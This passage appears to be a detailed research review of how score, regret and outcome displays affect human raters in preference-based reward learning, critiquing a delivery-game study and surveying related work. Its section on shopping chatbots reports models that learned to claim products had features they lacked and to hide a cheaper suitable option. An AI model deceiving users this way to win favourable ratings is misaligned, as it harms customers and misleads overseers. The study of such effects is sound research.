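A strict rule might produce the control group's results. Any left or right answer matches exactly one of the two models when score and regret favour different clips, and a sensible answer matches both when they favour the same clip. So for people who know the game, the two accuracies should add up to well over 100%, unless the models rarely agreed or many answers counted as failures under both. The control group's accuracies add up to only 104.5%. This doesn't prove that a strict rule was used, because the low total could also come from the method for choosing pairs, which deliberately included many on which the models disagree.

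The averages also don't show whether some raters always ignored the figures or all raters sometimes did. If 52% of the score group always followed the score, and the other 48% ignored it and chose like the control group, overall accuracy would be 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.486, or 75.3%, as observed. For the regret display, the share who always followed the figure would be 45%. But accuracy in the score group would be about the same if every rater followed the score on three pairs out of four. The first case calls for clearer instructions or more attentive raters. In the second, raters may be weighing the score against their own judgement, and it is less clear that they should stop.

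The regret screen had its own problem, because two of its figures could favour different clips. In the first version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that the clips in each three-move pair began in different places. For example, one clip might start with a best possible score of 46 and end at 45, while the other starts at 40 and stays there. The opportunity costs are 1 and 0, so the second clip shows the better driving. But a rater who looked at "best possible score given your moves" would see 45 against 40 and pick the first. That choice would count as a mismatch even though the rater had used the display. A rater might also forget that a lower opportunity cost is better, since higher is better for every other figure in the game.

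Some of the remaining mismatches must be ordinary mistakes, but others probably come from people who understood the score and disagreed with it. Raters were asked to choose the better behaviour, and one who watches a van collect a coin while driving away from its destination may decide that the score is irrelevant. When the researchers later taught people to follow each rule instead of displaying the figures, accuracy was also near 75%, so the shortfall isn't unique to displays.

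### A changed rule or a better grasp of the game

The displays might have worked simply by teaching people the rewards. The score screen listed the parts of each score, so a rater who had forgotten the extra penalty for brick would have seen it again whenever a van drove over brick. When people know the rewards better, their choices will match any sensible model more often, even if their way of choosing stays the same.

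Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that the two effects may be mixed, but they expect the teaching effect to be small for two reasons. One is that everyone in the data had passed the quiz, so they already knew the rewards well. This is not very convincing, because the quiz covered whether roadblocks and sheep carry a penalty, but not how large any penalty was. Someone could get full marks without knowing that brick carries twice the penalty of plain road.

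Their other reason is much better. If a display mainly taught the rewards, the group that saw it should fit both preference models better than the other groups. Instead, the score group had the lowest loss under the partial-return model, and the regret group had the lowest loss under the regret model. This held at every positive scale the researchers tried. Better knowledge of the rewards can't produce this pattern by itself.

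This reply doesn't answer one version of the objection, which concerns only the regret display. To judge regret, a rater has to know the best route as well as the rewards. The best route is hard to find in the game, but the regret display gave raters the answer. A rater who had always wanted to pick the better decision but kept misjudging the routes would match the regret model more often after seeing the figures, because they would be applying the same rule to more accurate inputs. Knowing the best route wouldn't improve a rater's fit to the partial-return model, so the lowest loss would appear where the researchers found it.

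The score display is harder to explain in this way. Adding up three moves isn't difficult, and people who had just practised the game could presumably do it roughly by eye. Yet fewer than half of the control group's choices matched the score, compared with three-quarters in the score group. The display more likely changed what people paid attention to. It is therefore the stronger evidence for the paper's main claim, that an interface can alter how people turn a reward function into a choice. Another group that saw the reward for each type of cell, but no totals, would have helped separate the two explanations.

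### Differences between the groups besides the screen

The three groups did not judge the same pairs. The researchers collected data in two batches. In the first, every clip lasted three moves. In the second, one clip in each pair ended early, at the destination or at a sheep. This batch made up a much smaller part of the control group's data:

| Group | First batch | Second batch | Second batch as share of pairs |
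|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 39 people, 1,359 pairs | 25 people, 1,173 pairs | 46% |
| Regret | 43 people, 1,501 pairs | 22 people, 1,030 pairs | 41% |
| Control | 42 people, 1,418 pairs | 8 people, 375 pairs | 21% |

This matters because a clip that ends early often differs from its partner by about 50 points, and most people will get such a pair right with or without a display. A group with more of these pairs could have a higher accuracy just because its questions were easier. (The summary table in the 2026 version lists only the 39, 43 and 42 people from the first batch, which hides the imbalance.)

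We can calculate from the counts how much this could explain. In the most extreme case, the control group would have matched the score on every pair in its second batch and, to end up at 48.6% overall, on only 35% of its first. With the score group's mixture of pairs, it would then have reached 65.1%. The score group reached 75.3%, so at least 10 of the 26.7 points must come from something else, provided the pairs within each batch were similar across groups. The same calculation for regret gives 66.9%, which leaves about 9 of the 19.9 points.

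These are worst cases, and the mixture's true effect is probably much smaller. But they show that the size of the improvement is less certain than the table of accuracies suggests. Comparing the groups on the first batch alone would remove most of the problem. The researchers had every group judge the same set of pairs in their later experiments.

The filter is harder to check because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lost the records of the people they dropped and don't know how many there were. In the 2022 study, the same quiz threshold and sheep rule removed 93 of 143 people, so the number dropped here could also be large. It could also differ between groups. In the later teaching experiment, whose records survive, the researchers dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group and 1 of 11 from the group that learned to follow regret.

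The sheep rule in particular may have worked differently for people who saw figures. A clip that ends at a sheep has a score of about −50. A careless rater in the score group could avoid choosing it by reading the number, while one in the control group had to notice the sheep. The filter may therefore have left unusually careful people in the control group. They would probably follow regret more closely than most, which would make the regret display look less effective than it was. The filter may also have removed people from the display groups because they ignored the figures, which would make both displays look more effective. Without the records, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

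The group sizes in the second batch are also odd. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe random assignment to the three groups, and the first batch's sizes of 39, 43 and 42 are consistent with that. The second batch has groups of 25, 22 and 8. If the researchers had assigned people evenly and the filter had removed the same proportion of each group, a split this uneven would occur about one time in a hundred. Perhaps they aimed for fewer control participants, the filter removed more of them, or the control data came from somewhere else.

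### The control group and the 2022 dataset

The control group looks very much like the dataset that Knox and colleagues published in 2022. Both contain 50 people. The 2022 dataset has 1,812 choices, with 1,437 in the first batch and 375 in the second. The control group has 1,418 in the first batch and also 375 in the second. The two studies also have the same payment, recruitment rules and quiz threshold, and both are missing a consent form.

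Other details in the later paper don't match the 2022 study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that no two people saw the same pairs, but the 2022 dataset has 1,812 choices over 1,245 pairs, so many pairs must appear more than once. The 2022 method deliberately included three-move clips that began in the same place, but the first version of the later paper describes them all as beginning in different places. Knox and colleagues also knew exactly how many people their filter had removed, while the later researchers say they lost that information. These discrepancies could mean that the control group was new, but they could also be mistakes in describing older data, or apply only to the two groups that saw figures.

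Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 version of the paper mentions any reuse, so it is unclear whether it happened. If the researchers ran all three groups together and published the control group first, reuse would not undermine the random assignment. If they added the display groups later, some of the difference between groups could come from changes in who was working on Mechanical Turk.

The answer also affects how much evidence there is about raters who see no figures. The regret model did better in both the 2022 dataset and the control group, but if these are largely the same 50 people, the second result is the first one measured in a different way, not a replication.

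## Whether the displays improved the learned reward

Closer conformance is useful only if it leads to a better learned reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned a reward function from each group's choices, worked out how a van would drive to earn as much of that reward as possible, and scored the driving with the taught reward. Choices made with a display led to good driving more often than the control group's choices, except when the algorithm had all the data. Much of the score display's lead, though, may come from the pairs of clips that its group happened to judge.

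### From choices to a driving policy

The learned reward had the same form as the taught one. Each step had features, such as moving onto brick or collecting a coin, and its reward was the sum of those features' weights. The algorithm was given the features and had to find the weights.

Clips A and B from the earlier example both have three moves, so under the partial-return model the weight for a move cancels, and the predicted difference in score is three times the weight of a coin. The algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the raters' choices. It uses every pair twice, once in each order, so that it can't learn to favour the clip on the left.

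The regret model takes more work, because regret depends on the best policy, and the best policy can change whenever the algorithm adjusts a weight. Solving the whole game again after each of thousands of adjustments would take too long. The researchers used a shortcut from the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, which relies on successor features. These are the expected number of times that each feature will occur from a state onward if the van follows a particular policy $\pi$:

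$$\psi^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\psi^\pi(s)\cdot w$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of a step, $w$ lists their weights, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.999, close enough to 1 to ignore on short routes. A van that starts five moves from the goal and drives straight there makes four ordinary moves and one arrival. With weights of −1 for an ordinary move and 50 for an arrival, the route has a value of 46. If the algorithm changes the weights to −3 and 20, it can use the same counts to calculate the new value, 8, without working out a new route.

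Since these counts describe only one policy, the algorithm needs a collection of policies. For any set of weights, it estimates $V^*$ as roughly the highest value that any policy in the collection achieves, and it estimates $Q^*$ in the same way. These estimates can be too low if the collection lacks the best policy, but never too high. Knox and colleagues built their collection by drawing random weights, solving the game for each set and keeping every new policy, until 300 draws in a row produced no new ones. They then removed any policy that was also best under the taught reward, because someone with a real task wouldn't know the best policy in advance. This left 70 policies for the delivery game.

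Once the algorithm has settled on the weights, value iteration turns them into a policy. This method repeatedly updates the value of each cell from the values of the cells next to it until the numbers stop changing. The van then takes the action with the highest value and picks at random between ties. The researchers calculated the average total that this policy earns under the taught reward $r$, across all starting cells, and converted it to a score:

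$$\text{score}(\pi)=\frac{V_r^\pi-V_r^U}{V_r^*-V_r^U}$$

$V_r^U$ is the average total for a van that picks actions at random, and $V_r^*$ is the highest possible average total. Random driving therefore scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. If random driving averaged −60 and perfect driving averaged 40, a policy that averaged 30 would score 0.9. The researchers call a score above 0.9 near-optimal.

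### The results

The control group's dataset was the smallest, with 1,793 choices. The researchers randomly cut the other two datasets to the same size, split each dataset into equal parts and learned a separate reward from each part. Splitting a dataset into 20 parts, for instance, gives 20 training sets of about 90 choices each. They repeated this with ten random seeds and measured the share of training sets that led to near-optimal driving.

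Under the partial-return model, the score group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's at every training-set size except the largest, where the two matched. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a similar pattern for the regret group under the regret model. The groups generally ranked in the same order when the van only had to beat random driving.

The tie at the largest size probably means that both groups had enough data. In the 2022 study, both preference models led to near-optimal driving every time they had about 180 choices or more. On this evidence, a score display reduces the number of choices the algorithm needs in this game, but makes little difference when there are many. However, this measure wouldn't show a small improvement above the 0.9 threshold. In the 2022 study, both models always passed 0.9 on the large training sets, but the regret model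 had a higher average return than the partial-return model on almost all of them.

The researchers present these results as curves and compared them by eye, without a significance test. Their summary table labels the assessments qualitative. The ten seeds add less evidence than they seem to, because they reshuffle the same choices from the same people. At the largest size, all ten seeds give the control group the same 1,793 choices. A proper test would resample the raters to estimate how much the curves would change with different people.

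The learning algorithm's settings may also slightly favour the display groups. The later study reused settings that Knox and colleagues had tuned on the same map, using simulated choices that followed each preference model. These settings may therefore work better for choices that closely follow a model than for ordinary choices.

### The pairs that partial-return learning needs

The groups judged different mixtures of pairs, and this matters even more for the learned reward than for conformance. The 2022 researchers collected their second batch, which included clips that end early, only to help the partial-return model. When they learned from the 1,437 choices in the first batch alone, the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. Removing only the pairs with early-ending clips gave the same two scores. (Their printed formula divides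 by the best return alone, but they state that perfect driving scores 1, as it does in the later formula.)

A score as low as −12.7 suggests a van that never ends the game. At −1 a move and a discount factor of 0.999, driving forever adds up to −1,000, whereas hitting a sheep gives only −50. This is the earlier problem of a constant added to every reward. When raters choose by score between clips with the same number of moves, their choices are the same whether or not each move carries a penalty.

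A pair with an early-ending clip can fix this. Suppose one clip shows the van reaching the goal in three moves, and the other shows only the last two moves. The clips score 48 and 49, and the difference comes from one ordinary move. If the rater picks the shorter clip, the algorithm has evidence that moves carry a penalty.

Pairs like this also suggest how a score display could improve the learned reward. Both clips show perfect driving, with a regret of 0, so a rater without figures might reasonably answer "same". Under the partial-return model, that answer implies that a move carries no penalty. A rater who sees 48 and 49 is more likely to pick the shorter clip.

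But the score group also judged many more second-batch pairs. These pairs made up 46% of its data, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's. A random cut to 1,793 choices leaves these proportions about the same. The table shows how many second-batch choices an average training set would contain at three example sizes.

| Choices in the training set | Control group | Score group | Regret group |
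|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 90 | 19 | 42 | 37 |
| 1,793 | 375 | 831 | 730 |

With a small training set, the control group could do badly just because it had too few of these pairs, while the 375 in the full data may be enough. The score group's lead would then disappear at the largest size. A useful display would produce the same pattern, so the curves can't show which explanation is right.

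The later experiment that taught raters to follow a rule gives an idea of how much these pairs matter. Only 72 of its 500 pairs, which came from random driving, had a clip that ended early. The choices of people who had learned to follow the score fit the partial-return model well, but partial-return learning did poorly with them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the goal early, with answers calculated from the taught reward. With these pairs added, partial-return learning reached near-optimal driving more often for every group and training-set size.

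Some of that improvement may have come from the added answers having no mistakes. Even so, 50 pairs is few compared with the display experiment, where the score group had about 456 more second-batch choices than the control group.

The mixture is a much weaker explanation for the regret group's lead. The regret model scored 0.999 in 2022 without second-batch pairs, and it did about as well without early-ending clips as with them in simulations on 100 random maps. Adding the 50 pairs in the teaching experiment also made little difference to regret learning. The regret group may still have benefited a little, because early-ending pairs are usually easy to judge. Even so, the regret display gives stronger evidence than the score display that a display can improve what the algorithm learns, although the score display gave stronger evidence that a display can change how people choose.

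### A comparison on matched pairs

Most of this imbalance would be easy to remove. The smallest first batch has 1,359 choices and the smallest second batch has 375, so every group could contribute 1,734 choices with the same mixture, only 59 fewer than in the original analysis. The score group's lead at small sizes would then probably be due to the display if it persisted, and to the mixture if it mostly vanished.

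A stricter version would also match pairs on their differences in score and position, because the groups saw different pairs within each batch. The 2026 paper doesn't include either analysis, although its code and datasets are public. Even with matching, the control group's second batch would come from only eight people. Partial-return learning depends heavily on these pairs, so a few unusual raters could change the result.

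### Why better conformance may not improve the reward

Simulations support the idea that choices should match the preference model. In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that each learning method did better with choices generated by its own model than with choices generated by the other model. From 300 matching choices, regret learning reached near-optimal driving on 97 of 100 random maps, compared with 86 for partial-return learning.

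Regret-based choices harmed partial-return learning less than score-based choices harmed regret learning. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The partial-return formula adds up one number for each step and compares the totals. If raters follow regret, the numbers that fit best are the negated regrets of the steps, which researchers call optimal advantages.

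The algorithm learns these numbers and treats them as rewards, which is often harmless. A best action has no regret, so its advantage is 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage. An agent can therefore collect at most 0, which it does by taking a best action every time, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward. For a van on plain road, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0, while a move away has an advantage of −2 because it wastes one move and requires another to make up for it. In simulations, agents learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, because the immediate number already shows which action is best.

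The control group's choices may therefore have been good enough for partial-return learning. Raters who see no figures already lean towards regret, and the algorithm can often learn good driving from such choices even when it wrongly treats them as following the score. Pulling these raters towards the score could greatly improve conformance without improving the driving much. In the teaching experiment, partial-return learning did well with choices from people who had learned to follow regret, but poorly with choices from people who had learned to follow the score.

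Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the advantage result may explain this, but they leave the question to future work. The explanation doesn't fit their set-up exactly, because the algorithm in the delivery game learns one weight per feature, while in the advantage paper's main tests it could learn a separate number for every action in every state. If the features are only kinds of cell and object, no set of weights can give 0 to a move towards the goal and −2 to a move away from it on the same road, so the algorithm could learn only a rough approximation of the advantages.

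Errors in the learned advantages matter most when they affect whether the agent ends the task. When the agent returns to the state where it started, the state values cancel, so if nothing is random, the advantages add up to the same total as the true rewards. For a van that circles over coins, this total is 0. If errors raise every learned advantage by 0.01, the van gains by circling forever and never goes to the goal.

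Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing an agent that treats the learned advantages as rewards with one that takes the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total reward and whether the best policy ends the task.

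The advantage paper's remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every added step. This moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem. A shortage of early-ending clips could therefore hurt partial-return learning whether raters follow the score or regret. The paper concludes that the mistaken assumption is not disastrous on average, but warns that it often makes agents seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason.

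The advantage paper applies the same argument to chatbots. Raters usually compare single replies, so each clip has one step. The chatbot is then trained to maximise the number learned from these comparisons for its current reply, ignoring later turns of the conversation. Ignoring later turns is correct if the number is an advantage, but hard to justify if it is a reward. A display that made raters judge only a reply's immediate reward could therefore make this kind of training worse.

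As in the earlier gambling example, even perfect conformance to the score can lead to a bad reward when outcomes depend on chance. The 2022 study by Knox and colleagues included small maps where some cells ended the game with a win or a loss at even odds, while another cell gave a safe 50. The algorithm had 3,000 choices for each map:

| Win and loss | Choices that follow the score exactly | Score-based choices with logistic noise | Regret-based choices, with or without noise |
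|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −50 | 10 of 10 maps near-optimal | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| +1,000 and −50 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| +100 and −1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| +100 and −1,000 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the last row, choices that followed the score less closely produced a much better result, because the mistakes carried information about the size of the rewards. A score display that raised noiseless accuracy to 100% would have made the learned reward much worse on these maps.

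Driving well on one map also doesn't prove that the weights are right. A learned reward that slightly overvalues coins might still send the van to the goal from every cell on that map, but fail on a map with more coins. Knox and colleagues tested for this in 2022 by trying their learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same taught reward. With training sets of about 90 or 360 choices, partial-return learning fell short of near-optimal driving about twice as often as regret learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no such test for the displays. That test would better show whether a display improved the reward itself, since the best route changes from map to map while the correct weights stay the same.

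## Other studies that showed scores or outcomes to raters

The display experiment used one small game and raters who had learned its reward function. Other researchers have shown scores or outcomes to people judging robot arms, shopping advice and computer programs. Most of them were comparing learning methods or AI models, so they showed every rater the same screen and had no control group for measuring the display's effect. But their conditions were closer to those of a real project, because their raters judged behaviour that can look good or bad in many more ways than a van on a grid.

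### Scores above robot clips

Cao and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a window open. Their method starts with a rough hand-written reward, in this case for keeping the robot's hand close to the window, and learns a correction to it from human choices. Five volunteers received a description of the task, did a short practice round and compared pairs of animations using the arrow keys. A number above each animation showed the clip's total reward. The volunteers could press the space bar for a tie, but the researchers asked them to avoid ties and offered the totals as a guide for difficult pairs.

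The volunteers made 20 choices after every 10,000 steps of training, up to 400 in total. With so few choices, the arm learned to open the window faster and more reliably than it did with PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns the whole reward from choices. No group judged the animations without the totals, so the study can't show whether the totals helped.

Cao and colleagues give an example pair of clips and report that in comparisons of this kind, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. They explain that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a person watching it. They give no count, and their remark covers only pairs like the example. It probably doesn't hold for the choices as a whole. The algorithm gives higher rewards to whatever people choose, so if most choices had favoured the lower total, the arm would have been unlikely to learn to open the window.

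The way the simulator calculates reward may give volunteers another reason to prefer the clip with the lower total. At each step, it combines two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far the window is open and one for how close the hand is to the handle, into a reward of up to 10. In this study's standard settings, a clip that begins with the window already open and the hand on the handle can earn 10 on all 50 steps, or 500 in total, although the arm achieves nothing new. A clip that begins with the window shut and shows a clean push must total less than 500, because its early steps earn little. A volunteer who picks the clean push may be judging how much the arm improved its position, as raters without figures tended to do in the delivery game. Cao and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs were of this kind.

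In the delivery game, raters who saw the scores followed them on about three-quarters of all pairs. The contrast with the window task is smaller than it seems, because the remark about that task covers only some of its pairs. But the two studies differed in ways that probably matter. The van moves one cell at a time, so its style of movement can't vary much, while a robot arm can jerk, overshoot or take a detour, which the total may barely reflect. The delivery-game raters had also practised earning the score, and their screen broke it down into its parts. The volunteers in the window task saw only a total, so anyone who didn't know the formula couldn't tell whether a lead of 30 was large or trivial.

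The instructions also differed. Nobody told the delivery-game raters how to use the scores, whereas Cao and colleagues presented the totals as a tiebreaker, so a volunteer who already preferred one clip had no reason to look at them. The study can't separate these explanations, but adding a group that learned the window task's reward function before judging the same animations would help distinguish them.

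The two research teams also disagree about whether a choice against the score is a mistake. In the delivery game, a rater who ignored the score was departing from the reward function that the algorithm was supposed to learn. Cao and colleagues asked people because human judgement differs from the total, and they did not want the total to decide which choice was right.

Their simulations give some idea of how much mistakes can reduce success. A script picked the clip with the higher total in a button-pressing task, and the researchers then flipped a fixed share of its answers at random. An existing method called MRN succeeded 16.0% of the time with 10% of answers flipped, and 2.3% with 15% flipped. Adding a hand-written reward raised success to 98.8% and 46.0%, respectively. In another test, the script followed the logistic formula, so it made most of its mistakes on close pairs, and PEBBLE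 succeeded 71.8% of the time.

Those tests used different base methods and training lengths, so they don't isolate the effect of the type of mistake. But Cao and colleagues point out that random flips affect easy and hard pairs alike, and produce answers that no reward function can explain. The slips of attention that raters still make when they can see scores are probably of this type.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), raters watch two complete recordings of a robot doing a task such as folding shorts or setting a table. They then say which recording is better on each of several qualities, such as speed or carefulness, and can name these qualities themselves. The researchers use complete recordings partly because two short clips may come from different stages of a task and be hard to compare, as in the window example.

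Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods that learn from success labels or from a single overall choice. The study didn't test a score display, but its raters could record that a clip was both fast and careless, whereas Cao and colleagues' volunteers had to express their whole judgment with one key press.

### Figures shown to people who train an agent

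Some researchers have shown figures to people who were training an agent directly rather than comparing clips. In the TAMER framework, a person judges an agent's actions, and the agent learns by treating these judgements as rewards. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues studied whether an agent that shares information about itself can get more and better feedback from its trainer.

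The type of information shown to trainers matters. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that trainers tend to give plenty of feedback early on and very little later, and that telling them how their agent performs relative to other people's agents can greatly affect their engagement. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) warn that trainers who see the agent's uncertainty may give poor feedback just to lower it, without improving the agent's performance on its task.

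This problem arises because the trainer's feedback changes the figure on the screen. A rater who compares two recorded clips can't raise either clip's score, so the delivery-game raters had nothing to gain by trying. If an interface displayed estimates that changed with the raters' choices, they would be in much the same position as the trainers.

### Judging advice after seeing what it led to

Raters can also see the consequences of behaviour instead of a score. Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. In a typical case, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution can choose between three models. Only the chatbot has information on each model's features. The customer asks it questions, then buys one of the televisions or leaves.

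The researchers scored each visit by what the customer ended up with. Leaving without a purchase scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

To train the chatbots, a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, took the place of human raters. For each task, it supplied 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training. In one version, it judged the conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, it first learned whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement. The table shows the results for one of the chatbots, Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

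| When the judge gave its feedback | Satisfaction | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average value of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, yet these customers were almost perfectly satisfied. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the feedback included outcomes, satisfaction fell but customers did much better. Unlike most of the other studies, this one is a controlled test of whether showing outcomes improves what an agent learns. However, its raters were language models.

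Liang and colleagues explain the result by noting that feedback given before the outcome depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. Exaggerating can't change the simulated outcome as long as the simulator doesn't see the sales talk, so even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot nothing to gain from a false claim. The last row of the table supports this, since the smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately and still removed most of the harm.

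They also prove a result about how much of the future a rater needs to see. Suppose the rater chooses by the logistic formula and sees $N$ steps of what happens after the conversation. The part of the future that the rater doesn't see can change the difference in total reward between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 when $N=0$, 3.1 when $N=10$ and 0.4 when $N=30$. So as raters see further ahead, their choices get closer to those of someone who saw the whole future. The proof covers only the error from the missing part of the future, and errors in the simulated part add to it.

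After the training, Liang and colleagues ran a separate study in which 200 people recruited online shopped with a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback, and half used a version trained on simulated outcomes. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

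Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 before the outcome to 2.65 after it. Among those who used the other chatbot, the average hardly changed, going from 3.69 to 3.71. When buyers could return their purchase, 64% did so in the first group and 23% in the second.

This is good evidence that outcomes change how people judge advice. Everyone rated the service twice, and the second group's average stayed steady, which suggests that being asked again doesn't lower ratings by itself. A stricter control would have asked some people for a second rating without telling them the outcome. The study also didn't train a chatbot on the human ratings, so it doesn't directly show that training on ratings from people who see outcomes would make one honest.

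A check on how well the language model imitates people links the two parts. In ten scenarios, 30 people each said which of two shops they preferred, and the model agreed with the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 70%. People also based their choices on their conversations with the shops, so the check provides little evidence about whether the model reacts to outcomes as people do.

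An outcome display can also leave out important information. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three options had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 one and told the customer that nothing else was suitable. The purchase met the requirement, so a judge who saw only that result would find nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this form of feedback may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. They also tested a version that gave the judge full information about the outcome, which would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher.

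### Judging programs by running them

Comparing two long programs by reading them is hard because the reader has to imagine what each one will do. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a public website that runs the programs. A visitor asks for a web page, a small game or some other software, and two anonymous language models each write a version. The site runs both and shows the results with the code. The visitor can click on buttons, play the game or edit the code before voting for one version, a tie or "both bad". The site shows nothing until both versions are ready, so that visitors don't favour the faster model.

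In five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten language models. The researchers analysed 4,731 votes, excluding conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran. Every vote they analysed therefore came from a visitor who could see a program run. The conversations in which no code ran might have offered a rough comparison, although visitors who ran nothing probably differed in other ways too.

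Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see the results to judge code reliably. In their example, the code for two versions of a photo gallery looks equally reasonable, but one version is clearly better once the site runs them. The example is convincing, but they did not have one group of people vote on the code alone and another vote after running it.

The researchers did make this comparison with language models. Fifteen models tried to predict the human votes, once from the conversation and code alone and once with the results added, such as error messages and screenshots. The models had three possible answers, because "both bad" votes were counted as ties. Adding the results improved the accuracy of 13 models. GPT-4o, for example, went from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 58.7% to 66.2%. The other two models, both from the InternVL3 family, got worse, and the larger one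 fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

The improvement suggests that visitors based their votes partly on what they saw when the programs ran, but it doesn't show that their votes were better as a result. A model that sees the same screen as the visitors should agree with them more often, even if what's on the screen is misleading. For instance, an attractive web page can hide code that is insecure or hard to maintain, and a visitor who has just used the page may think less about this than one who has read the code. To find out whether running programs improves people's judgement, researchers would need a group that votes without running them and an independent measure of quality, such as a set of tests.

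The site's design avoids some problems of a numerical score. Visitors can try the parts of a program that matter to them, and nobody has to decide in advance how many points a working button is worth. However, different visitors may test different things, and a fault that nobody triggers will not affect the vote.

### When the result was partly luck

A bad result in the shop usually means bad advice, because the chatbot knew which televisions had 8K resolution. When chance plays a part, seeing the result may make raters worse judges of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* and point out that a result can be a fair clue to the quality of a decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. If the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, the result adds no information.

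In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a man with chest pain whose physician decided on a heart operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points (p < 0.001).

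The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether results should count. Seven said no, but they had rated decisions more highly when the decisions turned out well. The experiment may understate the effect, because each student rated both versions of every case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Another of their experiments is close to the gambles that separate score from regret. Forty students rated decisions about money from −30 to 30. In one set of cases, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he would learn how the gamble turned out even if he took the $200. The gamble was worth $240 on average, so taking the $200 gave up $40 in expected money:

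| What happened | Money received | Expected money given up | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble and won | $300 | $0 | 7.5 |
| Took the gamble and lost | $0 | $0 | −6.5 |
| Took the $200 when the gamble would have won | $200 | $40 | 9.3 |
| Took the $200 when the gamble would have lost | $200 | $40 | 15.1 |

A rater who followed the score would rate the winning gamble highest. A rater who followed regret, measured in dollars, would rate both gambles equally and above both safe choices. The students instead rated the safe choices above the gambles, perhaps because they disliked the risk. They also rated the same gamble 14 points lower when it lost, which a dislike of risk cannot explain.

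The bottom two rows show a problem that could also affect displays of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The man received $200 in both cases, but the students judged his decision more favorably when the gamble would have lost. An interface that played a single run of the alternative could cause the same error, because that run might be lucky or unlucky. A regret figure avoids this error because it is an average.

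Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person read only one version of the case, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Before rating the decision, everyone had to correctly answer questions about the risk of death and the result of the operation. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

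The effect was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, then about 78% of the time, a random person who read that the physician's decision succeeded would rate it higher than a random person who read that it failed. Neither study included people who read no result, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

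Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the result should count. Only 44 people said that it probably or definitely should not, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96, p = 0.03). Most of the others thought that it should, with group averages above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Baron and Hershey's students answered very differently. Raters who let luck affect their view of a decision may therefore be doing so deliberately, since many of them seem to think that this is the right way to judge it.

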